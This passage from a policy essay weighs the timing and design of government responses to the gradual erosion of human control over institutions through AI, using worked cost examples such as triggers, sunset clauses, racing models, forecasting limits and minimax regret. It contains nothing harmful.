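Real sandboxes only partly resemble the model. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) traces them to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which introduced the first in 2016. Companies that take part get temporary relief from some rules, whereas the model's limit binds every developer. The model seems closer to Koh and Sanguanmoo's other comparison, drug trials, in which a company gives a new drug to progressively larger groups and the regulator can stop the trial between phases.

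In the benefits agency, the government might let software decide 10% of claims without a caseworker. It would raise the limit only if inspectors found that caseworkers still caught most of the wrong recommendations deliberately planted in their queue. A year without apparent problems would not be enough, because a slow loss of influence could easily go unnoticed for that long.

But the model assumes that the regulator is more cautious than the developer. Here the government fills both roles, and the finance ministry may want the savings as much as any company would. A limit for each agency also wouldn't stop a thousand agencies from each automating up to it. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the sandbox to technologies with several dimensions, which suggests adding a limit on automation across the whole state, but they prove that result only for a regulator that doesn't learn. They also don't say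 where any limit should be, and acknowledge that policymakers can set it too high or too low.

### Triggers and if-then commitments

A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that brings a prepared measure into force. The best-known AI triggers are in the if-then commitments that Karnofsky (2024) describes in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay development or deployment if the safeguards are not ready. In Karnofsky's main example, the capability is guiding a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer must then reliably prevent users from getting such advice and protect the model from theft.

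People who disagree about the risk can agree on a commitment like this, because those who expect the capability soon also expect the safeguards soon, while sceptics expect to pay for little more than testing.

Nobody can test directly whether a model helps a novice build a weapon, so developers use easier tasks. A model that fails these tasks probably lacks the dangerous capability, but passing them doesn't prove that a model has it. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by starting safeguards when tests show that the capability is near.

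Setting a trigger early, with a buffer, catches more real dangers but also causes more false alarms. In the structural risk example, an extra percentage point of false alarms costs an unprepared government three times what an extra point of sensitivity saves. For a prepared government, the extra point of false alarms costs less than the extra point of sensitivity saves (0.12 against 0.15), because preparation makes the late intervention cheaper and more effective at preventing harm. Preparation therefore makes it reasonable to set a trigger early.

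Preparation can also save time. With the earlier rates for evidence and the intervention window, a government that needed five years to pass a rule had a 52% chance of responding in time, and the cost of waiting was 15.8. If a prepared rule took effect as soon as the evidence arrived, the chance would rise to 67% and the cost would fall to 12, including the 2 for preparation.

Companies have now tried triggers. Anthropic published the first policy that used them in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success because the policy pushed it to develop better methods of blocking dangerous content.

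The triggers were much less useful for persuading anyone else to act. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so the company could not show that the risk was low or that it was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It argued that a company pausing alone would fall behind less careful rivals, and that one company could not achieve some of the later safeguards by itself. Karnofsky (2026), who led the work on the change at Anthropic, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One reason he gives is that the old policy created the wrong incentives. A company has a strong reason not to declare that a model has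 crossed a threshold if doing so would require a very burdensome safeguard or a pause.

The old policy also let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor moved ahead without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, though they already doubted that the company would pause. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* goes further, arguing that AI has already met, or nearly met, conditions that people in 2020 might have set for a pause, such as apparently deceptive behaviour, and that companies should now stop.

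This record is discouraging for structural risk, where thresholds would be even vaguer. Researchers can at least describe the ideal experiment for a weapons capability, but not for a society's control over its institutions. Triggers for a single agency could be more concrete. For example, a rule on human decisions might take effect if caseworkers caught fewer than 70 of 100 planted errors, or if the number of trained caseworkers fell below 200.

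An agency could game both conditions by warning its caseworkers about the test or giving clerks a new job title. Independent inspectors would make that harder, and a modest first consequence, such as a duty to hire trainers, would give the agency less reason to hide the problem. Karnofsky similarly concludes from Anthropic's experience that commitments work best when their targets are ambitious but achievable. Officials might also ignore a trigger, so the measure should start automatically unless someone takes responsibility for stopping it.

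### Expiry dates

A sunset clause works the other way round. The measure starts today and ends on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it.

Suppose that 5 of the intervention's 15 units are spent in the first five years and the other 10 later. A government that adopts it with a five-year expiry date pays 5 for certain and the other 10 only if the harm proves real. The average cost is 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 7, the same as for preparation. Like a policy with recoverable costs, the measure is cheap to abandon if it proves unnecessary.

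A temporary measure may expire because the evidence is unclear, even if the harm is real. If there is an even chance that a real harm is still undetected after five years, and the measure then lapses, the average cost is 5 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100) = 16, compared with 15 for a permanent measure. This mistake is more likely when the measure is effective, because it suppresses the harm that would justify renewing it.

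Much therefore depends on what happens if the legislature does nothing, which is often the most likely outcome. Winter and Bullock note that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. For a slow harm, it seems better to require a review on a fixed date but keep the measure in force unless legislators vote to end it. If the government has learned nothing by the review date, continuing the measure leads to a loss of 10, while letting it lapse leads to an average loss of 20.

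### Reporting laws in three states

Several US states have begun to collect information from frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that both laws require large developers to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

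Williams and Freund note that SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. The law protects some whistleblowers, but Winter and Bullock consider that protection too narrow because it covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks.

These laws are useful but limited preparation for a catastrophe. They give the public regular information and companies practice in producing it. But Winter and Bullock point out that the California and New York laws essentially require documents that frontier developers were already publishing voluntarily, and that state governments generally lack the capacity to handle more sensitive details. Each company also writes its own framework, so it decides how strict the requirements it must follow are. The Illinois audits should at least make the information more reliable.

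The laws do almost nothing to prepare for gradual disempowerment. They require incident reports, but the benefits agency could automate its last appeal without an incident. The duties also fall on the developer, which may not know how many caseworkers its customer has left. A reporting law for structural risk would have to cover the institutions that use AI. Besides counting the decisions that no official reviewed, public agencies could publish the number of staff who can still decide a case themselves and the results of tests with planted errors.

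Even that information would have limited value to a government that couldn't act on it. In the structural risk example, improving the weakest sign to a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.05 would save an unprepared government only 1 unit compared with acting today. Preparing without improving the sign would save nothing, but doing both would reduce the cost from 15 to 9.1. A state that collects reports but has no staff or legal powers to respond therefore misses most of the benefit.

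### Delay and abuse

Preparing can become a substitute for acting. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic estimates that about 60% of the talent and funding in AI safety went into model evaluations and conditional commitments, at the expense of efforts to slow AI down directly. Another commenter thinks this overstates the shift. Karnofsky replies that politicians had even less appetite for an immediate pause. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe what a campaign for direct limits would have achieved with the same resources.

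In the structural risk example, if a government prepares instead of acting, learns nothing and never intervenes, its average cost is 22, compared with 15 for acting today. It can reduce that cost by setting a date on which it will decide even without new evidence. Because preparation has kept the price at 15 and the locked-in share at 0.1, intervening on that date would cost another 17, less than the 20 for never acting. For an unprepared government, intervening then would cost 36, so it should not intervene.

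The other danger is that a government will misuse what it builds. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposal for this reason. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appears to them to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a domestic company. They suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. A reader of Bullock's article raises a related problem. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which the reader thinks will make it very difficult to build an expert, independent staff there.

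Abuse is a particular concern for structural risk because the state is one of the institutions that people could lose control of. In the example, preparing is better than waiting unprepared by 5 units, so a one-in-ten chance of an abuse that did 50 units of harm would cancel the advantage. That chance depends on the kind of preparation. A power to order companies to change their models would also help a government escape public control, whereas a reserve of caseworkers who can refuse to apply an absurd rule would make that harder.

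## Many decision-makers and the failure to act on evidence

The structural risk example has a single government, which loses nothing to rivals while it waits and always acts once it has clear evidence. Real companies and countries have rivals, and a government that learns the truth may lack the power or the will to act on it.

### How a rival removes the value of waiting

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two companies, each developing an AI system. A system becomes better and safer the longer its company works on it, though each further month adds less. The first company to release gets the larger share of the market, 70% in Qi's numerical example.

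If one unit of time in the example is a year, a company without a rival would release after 2.4 years, at 91% of the highest possible quality. Two companies that both waited that long would split the market equally. But either of them could release a week early, with a nearly identical system, and take 70% of the market. The other company would expect this and plan to release earlier still.

The process stops at 0.38 years, when quality is only 32%. At that point, 70% of the market for a poor system is worth no more than 30% of the market for a good one later. Each company earns about 40% less than if both had waited. The system would still improve with more time, but a company that waits can't count on benefiting. If a third company shared the remaining 30% of the market, the first release would come at 0.17 years.

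Qi finds that a minimum quality standard works best. In the example, a ban on releasing any system below 93% quality would produce the best result for society, with release after 2.64 years. A tax equal to the harm that each system does would delay release only to 0.78 years, because being first would still be profitable.

Qi also claims that a mandatory waiting period between announcement and release lowers quality, because a company that can't change its system during the wait will announce a worse one earlier to keep its place. The model's equations don't support this. A fixed delay postpones the leader's and the follower's income equally, so the best time to announce is still 0.38 years, and the same system comes out later. Qi derives this much, but then subtracts the delay from the announcement date without giving a reason.

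If companies could keep working during the wait, a delay of more than 0.38 years would raise quality. A review that freezes the system prevents the company from improving it in the meantime, which is a reason to allow safety fixes during the review.

As evidence for the model, Qi points to November 2025, when four companies released frontier models within two weeks. A race would produce such clusters, but they might also occur if companies buy the same chips and follow the same research.

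### The company's option and society's option

Competition takes away a company's option to delay deployment. Society's option to delay intervention is separate, so even if a company can't wait to deploy, the government may still be able to wait to intervene. A government can also make every company in its territory wait, which removes much of their reason to rush. Competition affects the government's timing mainly by speeding up deployment, which may lock in harm sooner and leave less time to intervene.

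Competition also discourages companies from releasing a system in stages. Qi finds that a narrow first release is a good way to learn about risks, but that the stages become fewer and shorter as the advantage of being first grows. A regulator that wants evidence from limited trials may therefore have to require them.

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a company that can make cheap "patches", which are easy to undo, or costly "pivots", such as a new base model, which are harder to reverse. The company also decides how often to publish performance and safety results, and the model predicts that it will briefly stop publishing just before a major change. Buhai proposes ways to test this prediction but has not yet tested it. If it is correct, outsiders get the least new evidence just before the step that is hardest to reverse.

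Buhai recommends certifying that companies can roll their systems back. Certification would require practical tests, such as timing a rollback and checking whether engineers can remove one component without disturbing the rest. But Buhai's measure of welfare includes only the company and its customers. The benefits agency might restore last month's software in an hour and still have nobody who could decide claims without the software. A useful certificate for the agency would require testing the whole institution, perhaps by having staff work without the system for a week each year.

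### What one country can gain

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and models two developers whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both their incomes. Fudenberg and Koh note that the model may also apply to countries.

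Each developer continues as long as the proportional gain from a better system exceeds the risk of disaster. In one example, the better product itself brings a gain of 0.3 a year, and taking customers from an equally advanced rival adds another 0.5. The race can therefore continue until the risk of disaster reaches a rate of 0.8 a year, whereas developers not competing for customers would stop at 0.3.

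The developers eventually stop, because each can see immediately when the other has stopped and then prefers to stop too. If each finds out too slowly, or has too little trust that the other is rational, both may race until there is a disaster. Better monitoring usually helps, but it can also tempt each developer to wait for the other to stop first.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a country would gain by pausing work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant areas. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and express the loss from a catastrophe, *C*, as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

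A simplified version with two equal countries shows how the choice depends on *C*. Suppose a safe win is worth 1 and a loss is worth 0. Countries that make the same choice have equal chances of winning, and a country that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. The table shows the average result for one country.

| Its choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
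| Race | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If *C* is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does. If *C* is above about 2.3, a country should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. Both countries would then prefer a mutual pause, but neither can achieve it alone.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) considers a race already under way, which corresponds to the last column. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether the country pauses or races, so racing is better by 0.425 however large *C* is. Tan concludes that "warning shots", disasters too small to threaten humanity's existence, would not stop the race. This conclusion comes from the model, and Tan cites no case in which countries ignored such a warning.

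The cancellation depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no risk. If each racing country added an independent 15% risk, the total risk with both racing would be about 28%, and a country should then pause even against a racing rival once *C* exceeded about 2.8. A warning shot could also matter before the race became unstoppable. If it convinced both countries that *C* was 3 instead of 1, a mutual pause would become stable, though they would still have to agree on one.

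Structural risk gives a country more reason to act alone, because more of the harm stays within its borders. If a country keeps its caseworkers, its citizens keep some influence over how the state treats them, whatever its neighbours do. But trade and military competition will bring some pressure from abroad.

Suppose that a country acting alone can prevent only 60% as much harm as it could with other countries. In the structural risk example, acting alone today would cost 15 + 0.2 × 40 = 23, which is worse than the 20 for never acting. If the country waited for clear evidence and then acted alone, the average cost would be 17.6. If other countries joined it today, making the measure fully effective, the cost would again be 15. The country should therefore prefer joint action now to waiting and acting alone, although waiting would still be better if it could rely on its partners to act later.

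A country can also delay its own deployment and learn from what happens elsewhere. It would keep its caseworkers, but its services would be slower in the meantime. This works only if some other country goes first.

### When a later decision is a real option

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* takes its warning about credible rights from Adner and Levinthal's *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), and the phrase summarizes their argument. They argue that a series of investments is not in itself a real option. Spending in stages limits a company's losses only if the company can abandon the project, and they give several reasons why companies often fail to do so.

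One reason companies continue failing projects is that nobody can prove that a project has failed for good. A disappointing test shows only that the technology didn't work in that form, in that market and by that date. Another reason is that people inside a company have different interests. Executives with many projects may lose little when one ends, but the managers of that project may have staked their careers on it. Managers at one technology company used the name "death row" for projects that the company had formally decided to end but that continued anyway.

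The benefits agency could easily fall into the same trap, even though automating one type of claim at a time looks cautious because it seems to let the agency stop after any stage. After each bad result, the supplier can promise that the next version will fix the problem, and the officials who run the programme have good reason to believe it.

Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to decide in advance what a project may attempt, how long it has and which results will end it. They accept that some discoveries will be lost as a result. For example, software that is bad at deciding claims might turn out to be good at finding people who are owed money, but a strict rule would still end the project.

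The option to intervene needs to be defined with the same discipline. *Real options theory in strategic management* defines an option as the right to take a specified action at a specified cost. Adner and Levinthal's 2004 reply to critics, *Real options and real tradeoffs*, likewise contrasts open-ended experiments with investments that give "privileged access" to follow-on investments specified beforehand.

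A government that promises to respond if problems arise has not said what it would do or what that would cost. To have a real option to require human decisions at the agency later, it would need the legal power to do so, a contract that allows the change, people who could do the work and a rough idea of the price. Much of what it buys by preparing is this option. If it could never meet these requirements, waiting would be the same as never acting, and would cost 20 instead of 12.

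### Whether governments act on clear evidence

A government with a real option may still not use it. If its chance of acting on clear evidence is below 0.625, waiting unprepared is worse than acting today. The calculation is the same as for a response that comes too late. For a prepared government, the average cost of waiting is 22 minus 15 times that chance, so waiting is worse than acting today if the chance is below 0.47.

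These limits assume that the evidence always arrives in time. If the chance of that is 67%, the illustrative figure used earlier, an unprepared government would have to act on the evidence at least 94% of the time to justify waiting, and a prepared one at least 70%.

A government that would ignore clear evidence in five years is unlikely to act on weak evidence today. The calculation therefore matters most to a government that is willing to act now but can't be sure its successors would act later.

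Governments have responded to environmental and health warnings at very different speeds. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals responsible. British factory inspectors warned about the effects of asbestos dust in 1898, but the first regulations to control the dust came in 1931, and Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

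Scientists could measure the ozone hole directly, and relatively few companies made the chemicals. Asbestos diseases took decades to appear, and many industries had come to depend on it. Gradual disempowerment resembles asbestos more closely in both respects. But two famous cases can't show how often governments act, because people tend to remember the quickest and slowest responses.

Some governments have acted on AI and then changed course. Qi notes that a US executive order of October 2023 required developers of frontier models to report to the government, and that the next administration revoked it 15 months later, on 20 January 2025. California replaced the vetoed SB 1047 with SB 53, which requires only transparency, not tests of quality.

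The evidence of danger was disputed in both cases, so they don't show how often a government would act on clear evidence. But the executive order shows that a change of government can quickly remove a measure that a patient policymaker was counting on.

### A decision-maker that changes while it waits

The harm itself may also reduce the chance of acting. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about human extinction. Some people want to prevent extinction partly so that later generations can decide, with more knowledge, whether humanity should continue. The post argues that people in the worst futures would probably lack the ability or the motivation to make that decision well, so the option would be usable mainly in futures that were already going fairly well.

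Gradual disempowerment could have the same effect on the option to intervene. Legislators who read only AI summaries may not notice what the summaries leave out, and citizens who rely on AI for advice may be slower to object. The government could then miss the evidence as well as fail to act on it.

Using only the average chance of acting hides this problem. Suppose a real harm is equally likely to be mild, at 50, or severe, at 150, so the average is still 100. The locked-in share and the price of intervening are the same as before. If the government has a 65% chance of acting in either case, waiting costs 14.8, slightly less than acting today. Now suppose the chance is 90% if the harm is mild but only 40% if it is severe. The average chance is still 65%, but waiting costs about 16.6, so the government should act today.

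The capacity to act could also decline steadily. If a government's chance of acting started at 0.9 and fell by 0.05 a year, it would drop below 0.625 after five and a half years. If the government waited ten years for better evidence, its chance of acting on that evidence would be 0.4.

If this decline were already far advanced, people would probably be paying less attention to AI's risks. The polls in Roussel and colleagues' paper show widespread concern. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and about 60% supported a six-month pause in development. In later polling by the Future of Life Institute, which had called for that pause, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of the paper's authors work at the institute, but a Reuters/Ipsos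 poll supported the finding. Because the polls asked different questions, they can't show how much concern has risen, and none is from 2026.

The evidence of growing political attention is stronger, because proposals in the US Congress shifted during 2026 from overriding state AI laws towards regulating frontier AI. This counts against the idea that people have already lost the ability to notice or debate the risks. It is much weaker evidence about what will happen once institutions depend on AI, which is when that ability should decline most. Like the state reporting laws, the newer proposals focus on AI developers rather than the institutions that use AI.

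If greater public attention raised the chance of acting on clear evidence from 0.6 to 0.8, the cost of waiting would fall from 15.2 to 13.6, making waiting better than acting today. This would hold only if the attention lasted until the evidence arrived. A government could make its later response less dependent on attention by passing a law now to keep a reserve of caseworkers and set a trigger for human decisions. A later government could repeal the law, but only with the legislature's agreement, whereas a new president could revoke the 2023 order on the first day in office.

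## When probabilities and losses cannot be estimated

Every comparison so far has needed the probability and size of a harm, and nobody can measure either. A government that still has to choose can at least check which conclusions depend on the exact numbers, and whether other methods need fewer estimates.

### Probabilities that nobody can justify

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on forecasts of human extinction from AI. Their main concern is legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom should be able to explain why, including the basis for any probability it relies on.

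Forecasters cannot estimate structural AI risk by counting similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, because no past event is similar enough. Nor can they calculate it from a theory, as scientists do with asteroids, where thousands of small impacts show how often to expect a large one. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Data on today's systems would not help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that deaths caused by current AI are weak evidence about future technology or how society will react to it.

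These judgments differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with training and strong records in forecasting) spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

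Forecasters' track records can't settle whose estimates of rare events are right, because scoring methods barely penalize overestimates. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, a forecaster who gives a 1% chance to something that never happens receives a penalty of only 0.0001. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first had the better Brier score. Another common method, the logarithmic score, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who gives a 0% chance to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to pick a high number.

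Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone could know that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom, which is reasonable for a ban on releasing AI models. It is less convincing for the benefits agency, since a rule that officials must decide refused claims mainly restricts the state. A government that automates those decisions also exercises power over its citizens and owes them an explanation.

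In the structural risk example, a government that waits instead of acting today is in effect treating the probability as below 0.25, even if it refuses to name one.

A government deciding whether to divert an asteroid needs the probability of an impact if nobody diverts it. Another reader of the essay pointed out that AI has no clear equivalent, because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making them useful. The 0.2 in the example is meant to be the probability of harm if the government never intervenes. Suppose a forecaster puts that probability at 0.3 but expects governments to prevent the harm half the time. If asked only how likely the harm is, the forecaster would answer 0.15. A government choosing between acting today and waiting would wait if it used that figure, but it should act today because the probability without intervention is 0.3.

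### The record on AI progress

Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about forecasts of milestones, such as test scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. But in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

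The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey of forecasts for 2025 alone and found a better record. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasts of AI progress are therefore sometimes accurate, but they can be badly wrong within two years, and most of the recent errors were in the same direction.

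Superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that if any estimates of extinction risk deserved some weight, they were the superforecasters' rather than the AI experts'. Todd's results weaken that preference, since the superforecasters may have given low risk estimates partly because they expected slow progress.

The same results are a weaker reason to raise the estimate for structural risk. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Gradual disempowerment depends on how quickly institutions hand work over to AI, so these forecasts are more relevant to it than mathematics scores are. The missed forecasts matter more for preparation, because if software that can decide appeals arrives in three years instead of ten, the government has seven fewer years to get ready.

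AI may soon make forecasts cheaper without making this kind of question answerable. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to less traditional questions, including conditional ones. A government needs answers to conditional questions, because it wants to know how much influence citizens would keep if officials decided every refusal and how much they would keep otherwise. People might still disagree in 2050 about which forecast had been right.

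### How extreme losses decide the result

An estimate of the harm's size is as hard to defend as an estimate of its probability. If the harm is 1,000 instead of 100 and everything else in the example stays the same, the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × (300 + 30) = 66, while the loss from acting today is still 15. Preparing was the best policy with an expected loss of 7, but that loss rises to 25, which makes it worse than acting today.

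Acting today is better than waiting if the harm exceeds 150, and better than preparing if it exceeds 500. If the harm were a million, the government should act today rather than wait at any probability above about 1 in 20,000. Anyone free to assume a size for the harm can therefore justify the policy they prefer.

Some people count extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent all future lives, so for them reducing the risk takes priority over everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The same reasoning can apply to gradual disempowerment, since a permanent loss of human influence would also affect every later generation.

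But early intervention may itself cause extreme losses. A state that gained wide powers over AI might use them to make itself impossible to remove. Limits on AI could also delay a medical discovery that would have saved millions of lives. Suppose that any intervention, early or late, has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000, the same size as the harm it is meant to prevent. A government that acts today takes this risk in every case, while one that waits or prepares takes it only in the one case out of five where the harm is real. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is 25 from acting today and 27 from preparing. If it is 2%, the expected losses are 35 and 29. The better choice therefore depends on whether the chance is 1% or 2%, which nobody could measure.

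This means that an argument which includes an extreme loss on only one side has assumed its conclusion. The two extremes don't necessarily cancel out, since one could well be more likely than the other.

### Distant and unforeseen losses

Discounting reduces the present value of distant losses, but the rate is disputed. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, calculates that $100 in 50 years is worth about $37 today at a rate of 2% and $14 at 4%. If the $100 is 100 years away, it is worth about $14 and $2 at those rates.

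Now suppose the harm of 1,000 arrives in 50 years, and the government discounts only the harm. At a discount rate of 2%, the harm counts as about 372, and waiting costs about 28. At 4%, it counts as 141, and waiting costs about 14.4. Acting today costs 15, which is better than waiting at the lower rate and slightly worse at the higher one. Preparing costs about 12 at 2% and 8 at 4%, so it is the best policy at both rates.

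A government that can't choose between discount rates of 2% and 4% should use a rate below their 3% average. If both are equally likely to be right, the average present value of $100 in 100 years is about $8, compared with $5 at a rate of 3%. The $8 figure corresponds to a rate of about 2.6%. Pindyck explains that the gap between this lower rate and 3% grows with time, so uncertainty about the discount rate gives the most distant harms extra weight.

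Any list of outcomes will be incomplete. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that an estimate must allow for its own errors, and that this often matters most for unlikely but very serious risks. They reply that the allowance can only be a guess, because no model can calculate its own probability of being wrong. Suppose a model puts the probability of harm at 0.02, and there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong. If nothing is known about the risk if it is wrong, the overall probability could be anywhere from 0.018 to 0.118. The government should wait without preparing if the probability is at the bottom of that range, but should prepare if it is at the top.

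A related problem is a tipping point whose position nobody knows. Suppose the benefits agency can't recover once software decides more than a certain share of claims, and that this share is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%. Going from 50% to 60% has a one-in-five chance of passing the tipping point. If the agency gets through that step safely, going from 60% to 70% has a one-in-four chance, and if it reaches 80% safely, going to 90% has a one-in-two chance. The agency's past success is therefore no reason to be confident about the next step. Pindyck agrees that unknown tipping points are a reason to intervene earlier and more strongly, but points out that they don't settle how strongly. He asks, for example, whether countries should cut greenhouse gas emissions to 1930 levels.

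The possibility of unforeseen outcomes may also be a reason to prefer preparations that would help against several kinds of harm. A reserve of trained caseworkers, for example, would be useful in a cyberattack or a long software failure as well as in gradual disempowerment, whereas a rule written for one harm would probably be useless against any other.

### Breakeven analysis

In a breakeven analysis, a government works out how likely the harm would have to be for a policy to be worthwhile, then considers only whether the true probability is higher or lower. *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Gibson and Tang, 2025) includes this among the methods for judging AI rules whose costs and benefits are too uncertain for ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

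Two breakeven points matter in the structural risk example. The government should wait below about 0.06, prepare between the two points, and act today above 0.52. The table shows how these points move with the size of the harm. The numbers are illustrative.

| Size of the harm | Prepare if the probability exceeds | Act today if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.080 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.057 | 0.52 |
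| 200 | 0.036 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.017 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.11 |

A larger harm lowers both points, but the upper one stays roughly 8 to 12 times as high as the lower one. This makes preparation a robust choice for people whose estimates differ by a factor of five, but not for the forecasters in the 2022 tournament. If their figures applied to a harm of 1,000, the median superforecaster (0.38%) would wait, the median AI expert (3%) would prepare, and an expert at the upper end of the middle half (12%) would slightly prefer to act today. Their figures are for extinction, a narrower outcome than disempowerment, so this shows only how far apart such people are.

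The result also depends on how much preparation costs. If it cost 5 instead of 2, with a harm of 100, preparing would be best only at probabilities between 0.14 and 0.40. At a cost of 8.75 or more, it would not be the best policy at any probability. Breakeven analysis therefore doesn't require an exact probability, but it still requires all the other numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position for different reasons. They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. Preparation in the example fails the second test, because the government loses 2 if it prepares and the harm isn't real. It would pass if a reserve of caseworkers saved the agency at least that much in other ways, such as during software failures. The reader who thought that uncertainty cuts both ways proposed a further test,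 that the policies should help if the risk is high.

### Minimax regret

A government can also use the minimax regret rule, which requires no probability of harm. A policy's regret is the difference between its loss and the loss under the policy the government would have chosen if it had known the truth. The government chooses the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

In the example, the best policy is to act today if the harm is real, at a cost of 15, and to do nothing if it isn't, at no cost.

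| Policy | Cost if the harm is real | Cost if it is not | Regret if real | Regret if not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 27 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Act today | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Wait | 60 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Never act | 100 | 0 | 85 | 0 | 85 |

Preparing is the best choice under this rule. A government that wanted only to minimize its highest possible cost would act today instead, because doing so never costs more than 15.

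The margin between preparing and acting is small and depends on the size of the harm. If the harm is above 130, acting today has the lower maximum regret, because the part that becomes permanent despite preparation is large enough. At 1,000, the maximum regret is 102 for preparing and 15 for acting. Minimax regret gives extreme losses even more influence than expected value does, because it doesn't weight them by probability. With a harm of 100, the rule would favor preparing even if the probability were known to be one in a thousand, although the expected loss would then be about 2 from preparing and only 0.06 from waiting.

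Another weakness is that an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the government could also ban automated decisions completely. If automation is harmless, the ban costs 30 because the country loses all the benefits. If automation is harmful, the ban costs only 5 because there was little to lose. The ban's largest regret is 30, so the government would reject it. But adding the ban lowers the best possible cost if automation is harmful from 15 to 5, which raises the largest regret for preparing from 12 to 22. The largest regret for acting today stays at 15, so the government would switch from preparing to acting.

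### The precautionary principle

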